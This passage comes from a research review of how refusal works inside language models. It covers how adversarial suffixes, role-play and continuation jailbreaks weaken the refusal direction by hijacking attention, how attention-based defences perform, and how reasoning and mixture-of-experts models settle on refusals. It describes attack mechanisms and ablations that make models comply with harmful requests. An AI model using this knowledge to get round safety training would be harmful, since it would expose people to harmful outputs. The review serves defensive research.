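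However, Cheng and colleagues designed these interventions to test an added or subtracted vector, and they are weaker tests of the natural signal. The vector is an average that may include topic as well as refusal. The classifier that scored the replies detects harmful content, so a garbled reply would count as a restored refusal. Each intervention also covers all the later heads or all the later MLP layers, so it does not show which of them read the direction.

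Experiments on individual components in ordinary refusals have found less. When Frank removed the gate head's whole output, the later heads that Frank calls amplifiers often contributed less, but they may depend on something in that output other than the refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched late heads one at a time in a Llama model. Patching a single head turned at most 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests into answers, and none of the 15 heads tested changed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. By contrast, steering the stream at layer 30 alone lowered refusal of harmless requests from 55% to about 18%. Each late head may read too little to have much effect alone, or other components may compensate when one head is changed.

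There is much less evidence about the components that read the refusal direction than about those that write it. For the components that write it, Siu and colleagues assigned each attention block and MLP layer a share of the direction in four models, and Reblitz-Richardson ranked individual attention heads.

A direct test would be to run an ordinary harmful request and, in the input to one later component, lower the projection onto r̂ to its level on harmless requests, leaving the rest of that input unchanged. The component would count as a reader of the natural signal if it then wrote less toward refusing words, but did not do so after an equal change along a random direction. Cheng and colleagues, Tan, and Frank each cover only part of this test.

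### How refusal continues after the first word

A model computes each new token from all the text so far, so a refusal could continue for two reasons. Later tokens can attend back to the template tokens, where the refusal direction is still present. The words already written also make a refusal the likely continuation, since any competent language model would assign high probability to something like "cannot" after "I'm sorry, but I". Of the 91 refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* collected on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I".

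Late layers also affect the refusal's phrasing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed a group of features related to unsafe content at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. The replies changed from first-person refusals, such as "I cannot provide instructions", to third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* similarly found that choosing a different refusal direction mainly changes how a model refuses, and attributed this to a small core of shared features plus many that are specific to a style or topic.

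In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues studied Llama 2 and Gemma models and argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If so, the rest of a refusal follows largely from its opening, and safety training does little to stop a reply that has begun to comply.

Later work suggests that this depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with a method that trains in stages, so even standard training had some effect well past the opening. But these measurements are of unsafe text, so they don't show whether later tokens of a refusal depend on the refusal direction.

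Cheng and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B's predictions with and without the steering vector at 153,896 positions in existing replies. The vector changed the most likely next token at 26% of these positions. However, the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exceeded 5 at only 2,423 positions, or about seven per reply. Most of the vector's strongest effects may occur at a few points where the reply could become either a refusal or an answer. They don't report where those points are, but they found that training their other vectors on the first 64 tokens of replies worked much better than training on 512, probably because refusals usually appear early.

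They added the vector at every generated token, so their results can't show whether a refusal would continue without it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* compared adding a vector once with adding it repeatedly, though it used a direction for harm, not refusal. In a single pass through Sarvam-30B, adding the direction at layer 10 raised the log-probability of refusing words by 1.7 at that layer, but the gain disappeared by the output. Adding the direction at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction. But Sarvam-30B reasons before it answers, so it wouldn't be expected to refuse in the next token, and a single pass is a poor test of whether one addition can cause a refusal.

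Information about harm may also remain available without reaching the tokens the model is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of replies. Harmful and harmless replies were much easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens than at the last generated token, and the difference between them at the inserted tokens grew as the replies got longer. This fits the idea that template tokens gather information about harm, and suggests that ordinary words in a reply gather much less of it.

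A refusal can also begin partway through a reply. Lindsey and colleagues found this in a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had written "To make a bomb,", features for making a bomb were already about 80% as active as on a direct request. Even so, the model was more likely to finish the sentence than to continue with "I", which would have led to a refusal and had a probability of only about 5%. After the period, features for harmful requests and for the start of a new sentence together promoted "However", which began the refusal.

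Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the new-sentence features. With attention weights frozen, Haiku still mostly refused, starting with "I" instead of "However". When the attention weights could change, it continued to comply. In this case, the refusal depended on where heads attended, the part of the mechanism that mattered least when Cheng and colleagues added a vector at every position. This result comes from only one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues did not measure the refusal direction.

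Researchers could test whether a refusal needs the direction after its opening by letting a model write "I'm sorry, but I" normally and then removing r̂ from every position before it continues. If the model still declined, the opening words alone would be enough to sustain the refusal. If it answered the request instead, the later tokens must still depend on the direction.

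## How do adversarial suffixes stop the direction from being written?

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the suffix can change the model's activations only at its own positions and later ones, not at the request. The later positions include the template tokens where heads and MLP layers write the refusal direction.

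The heads therefore still have access to the evidence of harm that they normally copy from the request. If they write less of the direction, they are copying either less of that evidence or something else that counteracts it.

### The analysis of Qwen 1.8B Chat

Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix that made Qwen 1.8B Chat comply with a wide range of harmful requests. They took 128 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench and HarmBench that the model normally refuses, and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a newly drawn random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes control for the effects of adding any text, such as the greater distance between the request and the template tokens. As a baseline, they used 128 harmless instructions, which the model answers.

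The cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction was measured layer by layer at the last token of each prompt. It was very high for harmful instructions and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

Cosine similarity is the amount of the refusal direction in the residual stream divided by the stream's norm, so it would also fall if the suffix only increased the norm. The outputs of individual heads suggest that this isn't the main explanation. Arditi and colleagues used direct feature attribution to find the eight heads that wrote the most of the direction on harmful instructions. With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote far less of it than they did with no suffix or a random one. Because the random suffixes didn't have a similar effect, the drop probably isn't just a result of choosing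 heads with high output on plain requests, which might write less after almost any change to the prompt.

From the last token, the same eight heads normally attend mostly to the instruction. The adversarial suffix also shifted their attention from the instruction to itself, much more than a random suffix did. Arditi and colleagues describe this as hijacking the heads' attention.

A small calculation shows how this could reduce what a head writes. The head's output along r̂ is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to:

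write = Σ (attention weight on a token × units of r̂ the head would copy from it at full attention)

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on an instruction worth 3 units along the refusal direction, and the rest on tokens worth nothing. It writes 2.1 units. If a suffix cuts the attention on the instruction to 0.2, the head writes 0.6 units, even though the instruction is still worth 3.

The suffix can cause such a shift just by attracting attention, because a head's attention weights add up to 1. The head gives each token a positive strength and divides it by the total to get the token's weight. If the instruction's tokens have a combined strength of 7 and the other tokens 3, the instruction gets 7/10 of the attention. Adding suffix tokens with a combined strength of 25 would lower its share to 7/35, or 0.2. A random suffix with a strength of 1 would lower it only to 7/11, or about 0.64,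 and the head would still write 1.9 units. In a real model, the suffix can also change the template token's query through attention heads and MLPs in earlier layers.

This explanation fits the measurements, but Arditi and colleagues did not intervene on the attention weights, so the shift in attention could be a side effect of something else that stops the model from refusing. They also studied only one model and one suffix, because suffixes that worked across many prompts and models were hard to find. They acknowledge that their analysis is not comprehensive.

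### Is the shift in attention a cause?

Interventions on attention provide better evidence. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied more than 1,000 suffixes from GCG, a widely used automated attack, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. It combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts, and used a classifier to grade how useful and harmful the replies were.

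In a test on 1,000 successful attacks, blocking only the template tokens from attending to the suffix, in every layer, almost always made the attack fail. Blocking only the reply tokens in the same way occasionally stopped it. The suffix therefore acts mostly through the template tokens, before the model starts its reply.

The suffix does more than get the model to open with a word such as "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test on replies that already began by agreeing to help, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

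They also tested whether this route is sufficient. For 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded.

Both tests show that what the template tokens receive through attention is a cause of the attack's success. They don't show that the loss of attention to the instruction is the important part, because each test also changes what the heads copy from the suffix. In the example above, blocking the suffix returns the instruction's share of attention from 0.2 to 0.7, but it also stops the head from copying anything from the suffix. Patching the whole attention output also changes both the attention to the instruction and what is copied from the suffix.

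A researcher could separate the effect of the lost attention from the effect of the suffix's content by keeping the attention weights from the attacked run but removing what the heads copy from the suffix. The example head would still write only 0.6 units. If the model refused anyway, the suffix's content must have mattered more than the lost attention.

### How much a suffix dominates

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from each part of the prompt:

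dominance of a part = (contribution of the part · total attention output) / (length of total attention output)²

A part's contribution is the sum of what the layer's heads copy from its tokens, and the dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) in one layer and the instruction contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance score of 12/16 = 0.75 and the instruction has 0.25.

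One experiment compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting requests, commands to start with a greeting and a handwritten jailbreak, adding each to the same 30 harmful instructions. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes' dominance was more than 1.5 times that of the other suffixes. In successful attacks, the instruction also had very little influence. In an example about building a bomb, the instruction's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix became dominant after layer 15.

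Ben-Tov and colleagues define a suffix's universality as the share of harmful instructions it works on. Most of the suffixes they tested had a universality above 2%, and the strongest reached 20 to 60%. Across 350 suffixes, universality had a rank correlation of 0.55 with dominance at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance. The relationship also held when they used only prompts that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't simply a result of the model's decision to comply.

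It is less clear that dominance explains how suffixes suppress the refusal direction, because dominance measures the size of a contribution regardless of its direction. If the refusal direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the suffix in the example above writes 2.6 units along it and the instruction writes −0.2. That suffix would dominate the attention output while pushing the model toward refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the magnitude of the contributions, and leave their directions and the role of the MLP layers to later work.

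The layers don't match perfectly either. Universality was most strongly correlated with dominance in layers 18 to 21 of Gemma 2 2B, but Siu and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction worked best at layer 13 of this model. The components that write the direction measured at layer 13 act before layer 18. Dominance in the later layers may therefore have more to do with how the model reads the direction, or with other information that late heads copy from the prompt. The early fading of the instruction in the bomb example fits reduced writing better.

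### Does the suffix also write against the direction?

In the head from the first example, the suffix received 25/35 (about 0.71) of the attention. If its tokens contribute nothing along r̂, the head writes 0.6 units. If each contributes −1 unit before attention weighting, the suffix adds −0.71 and the head writes about −0.1. The suffix would then be writing against r̂ as well as drawing attention away from the request.

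*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* offers some evidence of this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It traces the refusal direction back through the layers, then splits each head's contribution between the request tokens and the attack tokens. In one group of heads, mostly in the earliest layers, the attack tokens lowered the contribution by about 1.5 standard deviations in the median case. In another group, in the middle layers, the attack tokens raised it by about as much. The request tokens had similar effects in both groups.

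However, these contributions are measured relative to each head's average on harmless prompts, so a token with a negative value adds less of the direction than harmless text typically does, but may still add a positive amount. The attacks included readable jailbreaks as well as GCG suffixes, so the result may not describe suffixes in particular. The early heads presumably affect the refusal direction through later components, and the method only approximates these indirect effects.

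The study also tested the early heads' causal role in refusal by pushing the outputs of a small group of them against the traced direction. Both models then complied with most requests they normally refuse, while doing the same to random heads had much less effect. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to prevent most refusals, but the study acknowledges that real attacks could rely on something else. Restoring the heads' normal outputs during an attack would be a more direct test.

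The middle-layer heads may explain why attacks only partly removed the refusal signal in these models. Under attack, the average absolute activation of later heads was 56% as large as on plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% as large in Llama-3. In Qwen 1.8B, adversarial suffixes made the residual stream at the last token look almost like that of a harmless request. These results may be compatible, because an average of absolute values counts writes against the direction as well as writes toward it.

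Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, have the largest test of whether suppressing the direction matters. They tested 10,000 suffixes on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each request and suffix, they calculated

push = amount of the refusal direction without the suffix − amount with it

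and measured how far the suffix moved the activations perpendicular to the direction. Suffixes that worked on requests other than the one they were made for mainly had a large push. The perpendicular movement was less important, and how much it mattered depended on the model. Requests that activated the refusal direction less to begin with were also easier to jailbreak. The similarity in meaning between two requests said little about whether a suffix that worked on one would work on the other.

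These results extend the link between suffixes and a weaker refusal direction well beyond Qwen 1.8B. But the push can come from lost attention, opposing content, or both, and its size doesn't show which. For the head in the example, losing attention to the instruction gives a push of 1.5 units, and a suffix with a value of −1 raises it to 2.2. The role of the perpendicular movement also suggests that, in at least some models, suffixes have an effect that the refusal direction doesn't capture.

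Adversarial suffixes can also suppress refusal features found with sparse autoencoders. Yeo and colleagues found GCG suffixes ineffective on their versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so they used suffixes from another attack. A few of the tokens in these suffixes strongly suppressed the refusal features. The more a suffix suppressed them, the less effect there was from also suppressing the harm features. The suffix and the harm features may act through the same pathway, or there may have been little refusal activation left to remove.

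### Attention slipping in other models

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the shift in attention itself in four larger models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For every head, they calculated

attention rate = attention on the harmful request with the attack / attention on it without the attack

at the last token of the prompt. The head in the earlier example would have a rate of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate across heads was about 0.8 at the start of a GCG attack, when the suffix was still ineffective, and about 0.3 at the end. The rate fell in the other three models too. Most of the loss therefore comes from the particular suffix and not from the extra length of the prompt.

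Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two attacks that use readable text. AutoDAN surrounds a request with a persuasive prompt, and many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of example conversations before it. The more of this added text they randomly replaced with a placeholder, the less often the attacks succeeded and the more the heads attended to the request. This is a useful control for such long prompts because the placeholders keep the amount of added text roughly the same.

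The measure includes every head, though, and most heads probably have little to do with refusal. It also uses ratios, so a head whose attention on the request falls from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as one whose attention falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Hu and colleagues did not check whether the heads that lose attention are the ones that write the refusal direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured the refusal direction but not attention. The evidence for the full chain that Arditi and colleagues describe, from a shift in the writing heads' attention to a loss of the direction, therefore still comes mostly from Qwen 1.8B.

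### Defences based on attention

If attacks work by redirecting attention, changing how the model attends should weaken them. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that takes the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens and reduces the 1% with the largest attention weights to a tenth of their size. Developers can apply it without knowing whether the prompt contains a suffix, or where.

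Hu and colleagues tested a defence called Attention Sharpening, which divides the attention scores by a temperature below 1 before the model turns them into weights. This makes each head concentrate its attention on fewer prompt tokens while keeping its total attention on the prompt unchanged.

The table gives results for both defences. AlpacaEval measures the quality of replies to ordinary instructions.

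| Defence | Model | Attack success, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the strongest contributions | Gemma 2 2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Reduce the strongest contributions | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Reduce the strongest contributions | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% |
| Attention Sharpening | Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 28% | 87.1% → 84.4% |
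| Attention Sharpening | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 47% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
| Attention Sharpening | Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 53% | 79.1% → 76.0% |
| Attention Sharpening | Mistral 7B | 100% → 75% | 79.5% → 78.1% |

The results don't show which defence is better, because the two were tested against different attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG prompts that succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. Hu and colleagues used only prompts that had already succeeded, taken from GCG and three attacks that use readable text. Both defences had little effect on ordinary use. Attention Sharpening still left Mistral 7B vulnerable to three quarters of the attacks.

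One defence weakens the strongest attention weights and the other strengthens them, yet both reduce attack success. A suffix may depend on a precise pattern of attention that almost any change disrupts. If so, we can learn little about the mechanism from a defence's success.

Attention Sharpening may even move attention further from the request. Suppose a head gives one request token a weight of 0.2 and one suffix token a weight of 0.8. A temperature of 0.5 squares the weights and rescales them to add up to 1, which leaves the request token with 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. Hu and colleagues suggest that if attention concentrates on the attack text, the model may lose track of the harmful request and write something harmless instead. The attack would then fail even though the refusal direction had not recovered.

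Reducing the strongest contributions reveals more about the mechanism because it doesn't return the lost attention to the request. Suppose the defence cuts what the example head copies from the suffix to a tenth. The instruction still has a weight of 0.2, so the head writes only 0.6 units from it. The defence's success is therefore hard to explain if only lost attention in that head matters. The suffix's content probably matters too. Alternatively, once early heads copy less from the suffix, the template token's representation changes, and later heads may attend to the request again.

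Two older defences alter the prompt instead of the attention weights. Token Highlighter weakens selected tokens, and SmoothLLM randomly changes several copies of the prompt and combines the replies. Hu and colleagues found that stronger versions of both restored more attention to the request and stopped more attacks. Token Highlighter reduced average attack success across the four models to 48%, about the same as Attention Sharpening's 51%. SmoothLLM reduced it to 29% but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 83% to 66%.

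Attackers who know about any of these defences may adapt to it. Hu and colleagues tested GCG attacks aimed at models that already used Attention Sharpening, and report that the defence remained robust, particularly in the models that were easier to jailbreak. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their defence on suffixes made for undefended models, so their results may overstate how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

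### Do readable jailbreaks work in the same way?

Readable jailbreaks use ordinary language, for example to give the model a role or set the request in fiction. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, on four models from the Vicuna, Qwen and MPT families. For each type that worked well, they averaged the change it caused in the middle-layer activations at the end of the instruction, and called this average a jailbreak vector.

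The vectors for different jailbreak types were fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the vector for one type while the model ran also stopped most successful attacks of other types. The GCG vector stopped all of them in the three models where the researchers could test it, even though most of the other jailbreaks were readable. Subtracting random vectors of the same length left 57 to 71% of the attacks successful on average, and part of the drop came from garbled replies.

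*Understanding Jailbreak Success* concludes that the jailbreaks share a common component. That component may be the refusal direction. If a jailbreak reduces the amount of r̂ in the residual stream, its vector points partly against r̂, so subtracting the vector adds r̂ back and would cause refusal whatever the original attack was. The different types of jailbreak could therefore all reduce r̂, but through different heads or MLP layers.

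The measurements of harmfulness only partly fit this. Most of the effective jailbreaks made the activations less similar to a harmfulness vector, which was computed at the same token as the refusal direction and from the same kind of comparison. But the attacks with the largest reductions weren't the most successful. On Qwen 1.5 14B, a prompt that gave the model an evil persona succeeded 97% of the time despite a comparatively small reduction. The study treats these results as correlational and suggests that a strong drive to follow instructions could also override a harmfulness signal that remains high.

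*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reaches a different conclusion, based on 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods. It trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The probes worked well on the attack families they were trained on but did not transfer to others. The paper presents this as evidence of distinct mechanisms instead of one universal direction. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a probe can rely on anything that predicts success within one family, including wording that other families don't share. The probes and the jailbreak vectors also measure different things. Attacks could all weaken refusal in the same final way even if different features determine whether each one succeeds.

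Unlike a suffix, a role-play persona or scenario placed before the request can change the activations at the request's words, because those words can attend back to it. It could therefore make the model represent the request as less harmful from the start.

The evidence suggests that this isn't the main effect. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and ran both with and without role-play text. They then measured how much of the usual difference between the two survived:

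surviving share = (difference with role-play · difference without it) / (length of difference without it)²

A share near 1 means the difference is about as strong as usual along its normal direction, and a share near 0 means little of it remains. When role-play succeeded, the difference stayed strong at the words of the request across three model families. At the template tokens that open the model's reply, it became weaker and its direction was less similar to the normal one. Where Chowdhury and colleagues could compare the two outcomes, the difference was also weaker when the model complied than when it still refused.

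Suffixes and role-play therefore seem to interfere at a similar point, between the request and the start of the reply. Adding back selected internal changes at the template tokens restored refusal, so changes at those tokens are a cause of compliance. This doesn't show that role-play hijacks attention, because a head could attend to the request as much as before but copy less evidence of harm from it, or another part of the prompt could add something that cancels the evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that the effect of one part of a role-play prompt depends on the others. A part that does little alone can matter in combination, so a role-play prompt may not have a single part that acts like a suffix.

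Other readable attacks may act later, with little effect on the writing of the refusal direction. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied prompts whose ending encourages the model to continue a harmful text. They attribute the attack's success to competition between heads that support refusal and heads that support continuing the text. They found both kinds by removing heads one at a time and checking whether this made the attack more or less successful.

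In Llama-2-7B-chat, the heads with the largest effects were in the middle and late layers, after layer 14, where Arditi and colleagues measured this model's refusal direction. They are therefore more likely to read that direction, or to compete with its effects, than to write it. Amplifying three of the heads that support refusal cut attack success from 16% to 4% on one collection of harmful requests, from 26% to 16% on another and from 58% to 16% on a third. Deng and colleagues also use the competition as a defence. They run the model once with the refusal heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified, then add the difference between the two runs' logits to the model's normal logits.

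This account differs from attention hijacking because a model could write the usual amount of the refusal direction and still comply if the push to continue were strong enough. Deng and colleagues did not measure the direction, so they can't tell whether that happened. They also limited replies to 32 tokens, which is too short to catch a model that starts to comply and then refuses.

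## Does the account hold for reasoning and mixture-of-experts models?

Most of the models discussed so far begin their answer right after the template tokens, and each of their layers has a single MLP that processes every token. Many newer models differ in one or both ways.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which can be thousands of tokens long, before it answers. Its template has one set of tokens to start the reasoning and another to end it and start the answer. A standard chat model has to compute whether to refuse by the last template token after the request, because the next token may be the "I" or "Sorry" that begins a refusal. In a reasoning model, heads and MLP layers could write the refusal direction at the template tokens after the request, during the reasoning, or just before the answer. Later tokens can also attend to the reasoning about the request.

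A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. According to the configurations listed in *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 8 of 256 experts per layer for each token, plus one shared expert, and GPT-OSS-120B uses 4 of 128. The layer's write is then

write = Σ over selected experts (router weight × r̂ · expert's output)

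Suppose an expert would write 2 units of the refusal direction on any request, but the router selects it only on harmful ones, with a weight of 0.25. The expert then adds 0.5 units to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. This difference comes from the router's selection, since the expert would write the same amount on either kind of request. The router may also read the refusal direction, if the amount of it in the residual stream affects which experts the router selects.

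### When does a reasoning model settle on a refusal?

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first tested whether the reasoning affects refusal. They used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and four open models. Two were small models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its much larger R1 (R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B). The others were Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each prompt they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

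In all four models, answers from the same chain of thought varied much less than answers from different chains. If a model had decided whether to refuse before it began to reason, the two would have varied about equally. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, though this model refused so often that its answers varied little overall.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then regenerated the reasoning from successively later sentences, on prompts where the outcome depended on the chain. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, an opening that described someone else asking the question led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while an opening that treated the question as the writer's own led to an average score of 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. These prompts were a selected minority, so the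 experiment doesn't show how often a first sentence matters.

### The refusal signal drops just before the answer

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal through the reasoning. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to tell refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, using the last layer's activations at the final template token before the answer. The probe was more than 95% accurate at that token. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

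In models that often comply with harmful requests, including the two R1 distills, the probe's score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in models that refuse reliably. It then fell abruptly over the few tokens that close the reasoning, a drop Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. The cliff was larger in deeper layers, and cutting the reasoning short made it smaller and refusals more common. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which refused more reliably, showed little or no cliff, so reasoning doesn't always produce the drop.

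Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse and that something suppresses the intention at the end. The probe can't establish this, because its training data contained no harmful requests that the model answered. A high score in the middle of the reasoning could mean only that the activations represent harm, which would fit the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in standard chat models. On that reading, the model recognized the harm but never decided to refuse, and the template tokens failed to turn the recognition into refusal. A second probe trained only on harmful requests, split by whether the model refused them, would help to decide between the two readings.

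Weng and colleagues found a similar separation in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Probes could detect harmfulness throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle than at either end. The study also measured how much more the MLP layers contributed to refusing words on harmful requests than on harmless ones. This difference stayed small at one quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the answer. Attention showed no comparable rise. With reasoning switched off, the difference just before the answer was 13.9 for the MLP layers and −1.5 for attention.

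The timing is partly a product of the measure. A word such as "Sorry" is unlikely in the middle of a chain of thought even if the model is certain to refuse later, so a score based on such words would be low there anyway. A low score therefore doesn't rule out an earlier write along the refusal direction. Where in the network the writing happens is better evidence that the account holds for reasoning models. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 66% of the positive MLP contribution in reasoning models and 64% in standard chat models.

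### Heads that write against refusal

Template tokens look much the same whatever the request, so Yin and colleagues suspected that attention heads bring in whatever causes the cliff. They scored each head by passing its output at the cliff through the probe:

score of head = (probe weights) · (head's output) + constant

This is direct attribution with the probe's weights in place of r̂. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores, meaning they write against the direction that the probe detects. Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads.

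Yin and colleagues then set these heads' outputs to zero and rescaled what remained to keep the model stable. Without this change, the two R1 distills gave harmful replies to about 32% of requests from JailbreakBench. With a cutoff of 3%, the rate fell below 10%. That cutoff would be about 31 heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B if it refers to all 1,024.

The heads probably contribute to compliance, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues describe no comparison with removing the same number of random heads. They avoided removing 10% of heads when generating text because the output might collapse, and a safety classifier would count a muddled reply as harmless. They also acknowledge that later components may compensate and that they did not examine the MLP layers. That omission is considerable because Weng and colleagues found that MLP layers contribute a lot at the same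 point in other models.

It is also unclear what the suppression heads respond to. They could be copying a plan to comply from the reasoning, or they could lower the score on almost any request. Yin and colleagues found the cliff on direct harmful requests too, so it can occur without an adversarial suffix or other attack.

A fine-tuning experiment supports the view that these models already have most of what they need to refuse. From 40,000 safety examples, Yin and colleagues selected the 700 with the largest gap between the plateau and the final score. Training on these 700 cut the rate of harmful replies to JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama distill and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen distill. Training on all 40,000 cut the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%.

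### An earlier drop, at the first word of the reasoning

A different drop occurs where the reasoning begins. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three R1 distills with standard chat models from the same families. They took refusal vectors from attention heads in the chat models and measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along them. This refusal signal was fairly similar in both groups while the models read the request. At the first generated token, it fell sharply in the reasoning models but stayed strong in the chat models.

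Part of this difference is expected. A chat model's first token on a harmful request typically begins a refusal, while these reasoning models nearly always begin with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse. The low signal may therefore mean only that the next few words aren't a refusal.

Still, adding the refusal direction at that token cut harmful replies on a standard test set from 49% to 15% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 37% to 7% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Making the models begin their reasoning with a single safety-related word worked about as well, cutting harmful replies to 20% and 4% respectively. This fits the finding that the first sentence can determine the outcome. It is therefore hard to say whether the added direction causes refusal directly, as in a standard chat model, or leads to cautious reasoning that then causes refusal.

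The two drops are compatible, since the signal could fall when the reasoning starts, recover as the model writes about the harm, and fall again when the reasoning ends. But the two groups measured different directions, so their curves can't simply be joined.

### Refusal in the activations and in the text

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the refusal direction from that of the written reasoning. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses and subtracted the refusal direction at one layer. The model answered from its original reasoning, from no reasoning, or from new reasoning written during the intervention. The table gives the highest rate across the layers they tried.

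| Refusal direction | Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Subtracted | Original | 39% |
| Subtracted | None | 70% |
| Subtracted | New | 94% |
| Unchanged | New | 48% |

The 94% is close to what researchers see in standard chat models, so the direction still has a strong effect if it can act on both the reasoning and the answer. But the original reasoning kept the model refusing 61% of the requests even without the direction's normal influence. Conversely, the new text alone made the model comply with nearly half of the requests (last row).

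This is the clearest change to the account, because a reasoning model can write out its conclusion and read it back, as well as pass information about the request through its activations. The 70% is harder to interpret than the other figures because the experiment covers only one model, and removing all the reasoning puts that model in an unusual situation.

The text of the reasoning can also change whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that argued for refusing harmless requests, the model refused all 7. Inserted reasoning that excused harmful requests made it comply with 6 out of 10, and with 5 in a repeat. Stronger excuses also lowered the activation along the refusal direction before the answer, but activation along about one in five random directions changed by as much, so we can't tell whether the text acted through the refusal direction.

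Directional ablation made all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied more compliant, but less reliably than in standard chat models. It also typically reduced their scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30%. The measured direction seems to overlap with something these models need for reasoning. The measurement may be at fault, since a difference in means can include more than refusal, or refusal and reasoning may really share a direction.

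### Which experts contribute to refusal?

The basic steering result holds in mixture-of-experts models. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, subtracted a refusal direction from the residual stream of GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE. With no system prompt, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 10% to 94% in GPT-OSS, from 46% to 92% in Mixtral and from 64% to 90% in OLMoE. The GPT-OSS result isn't directly comparable with the apparently weaker one from Yamaguchi and colleagues, because the two groups used different interventions and graders.

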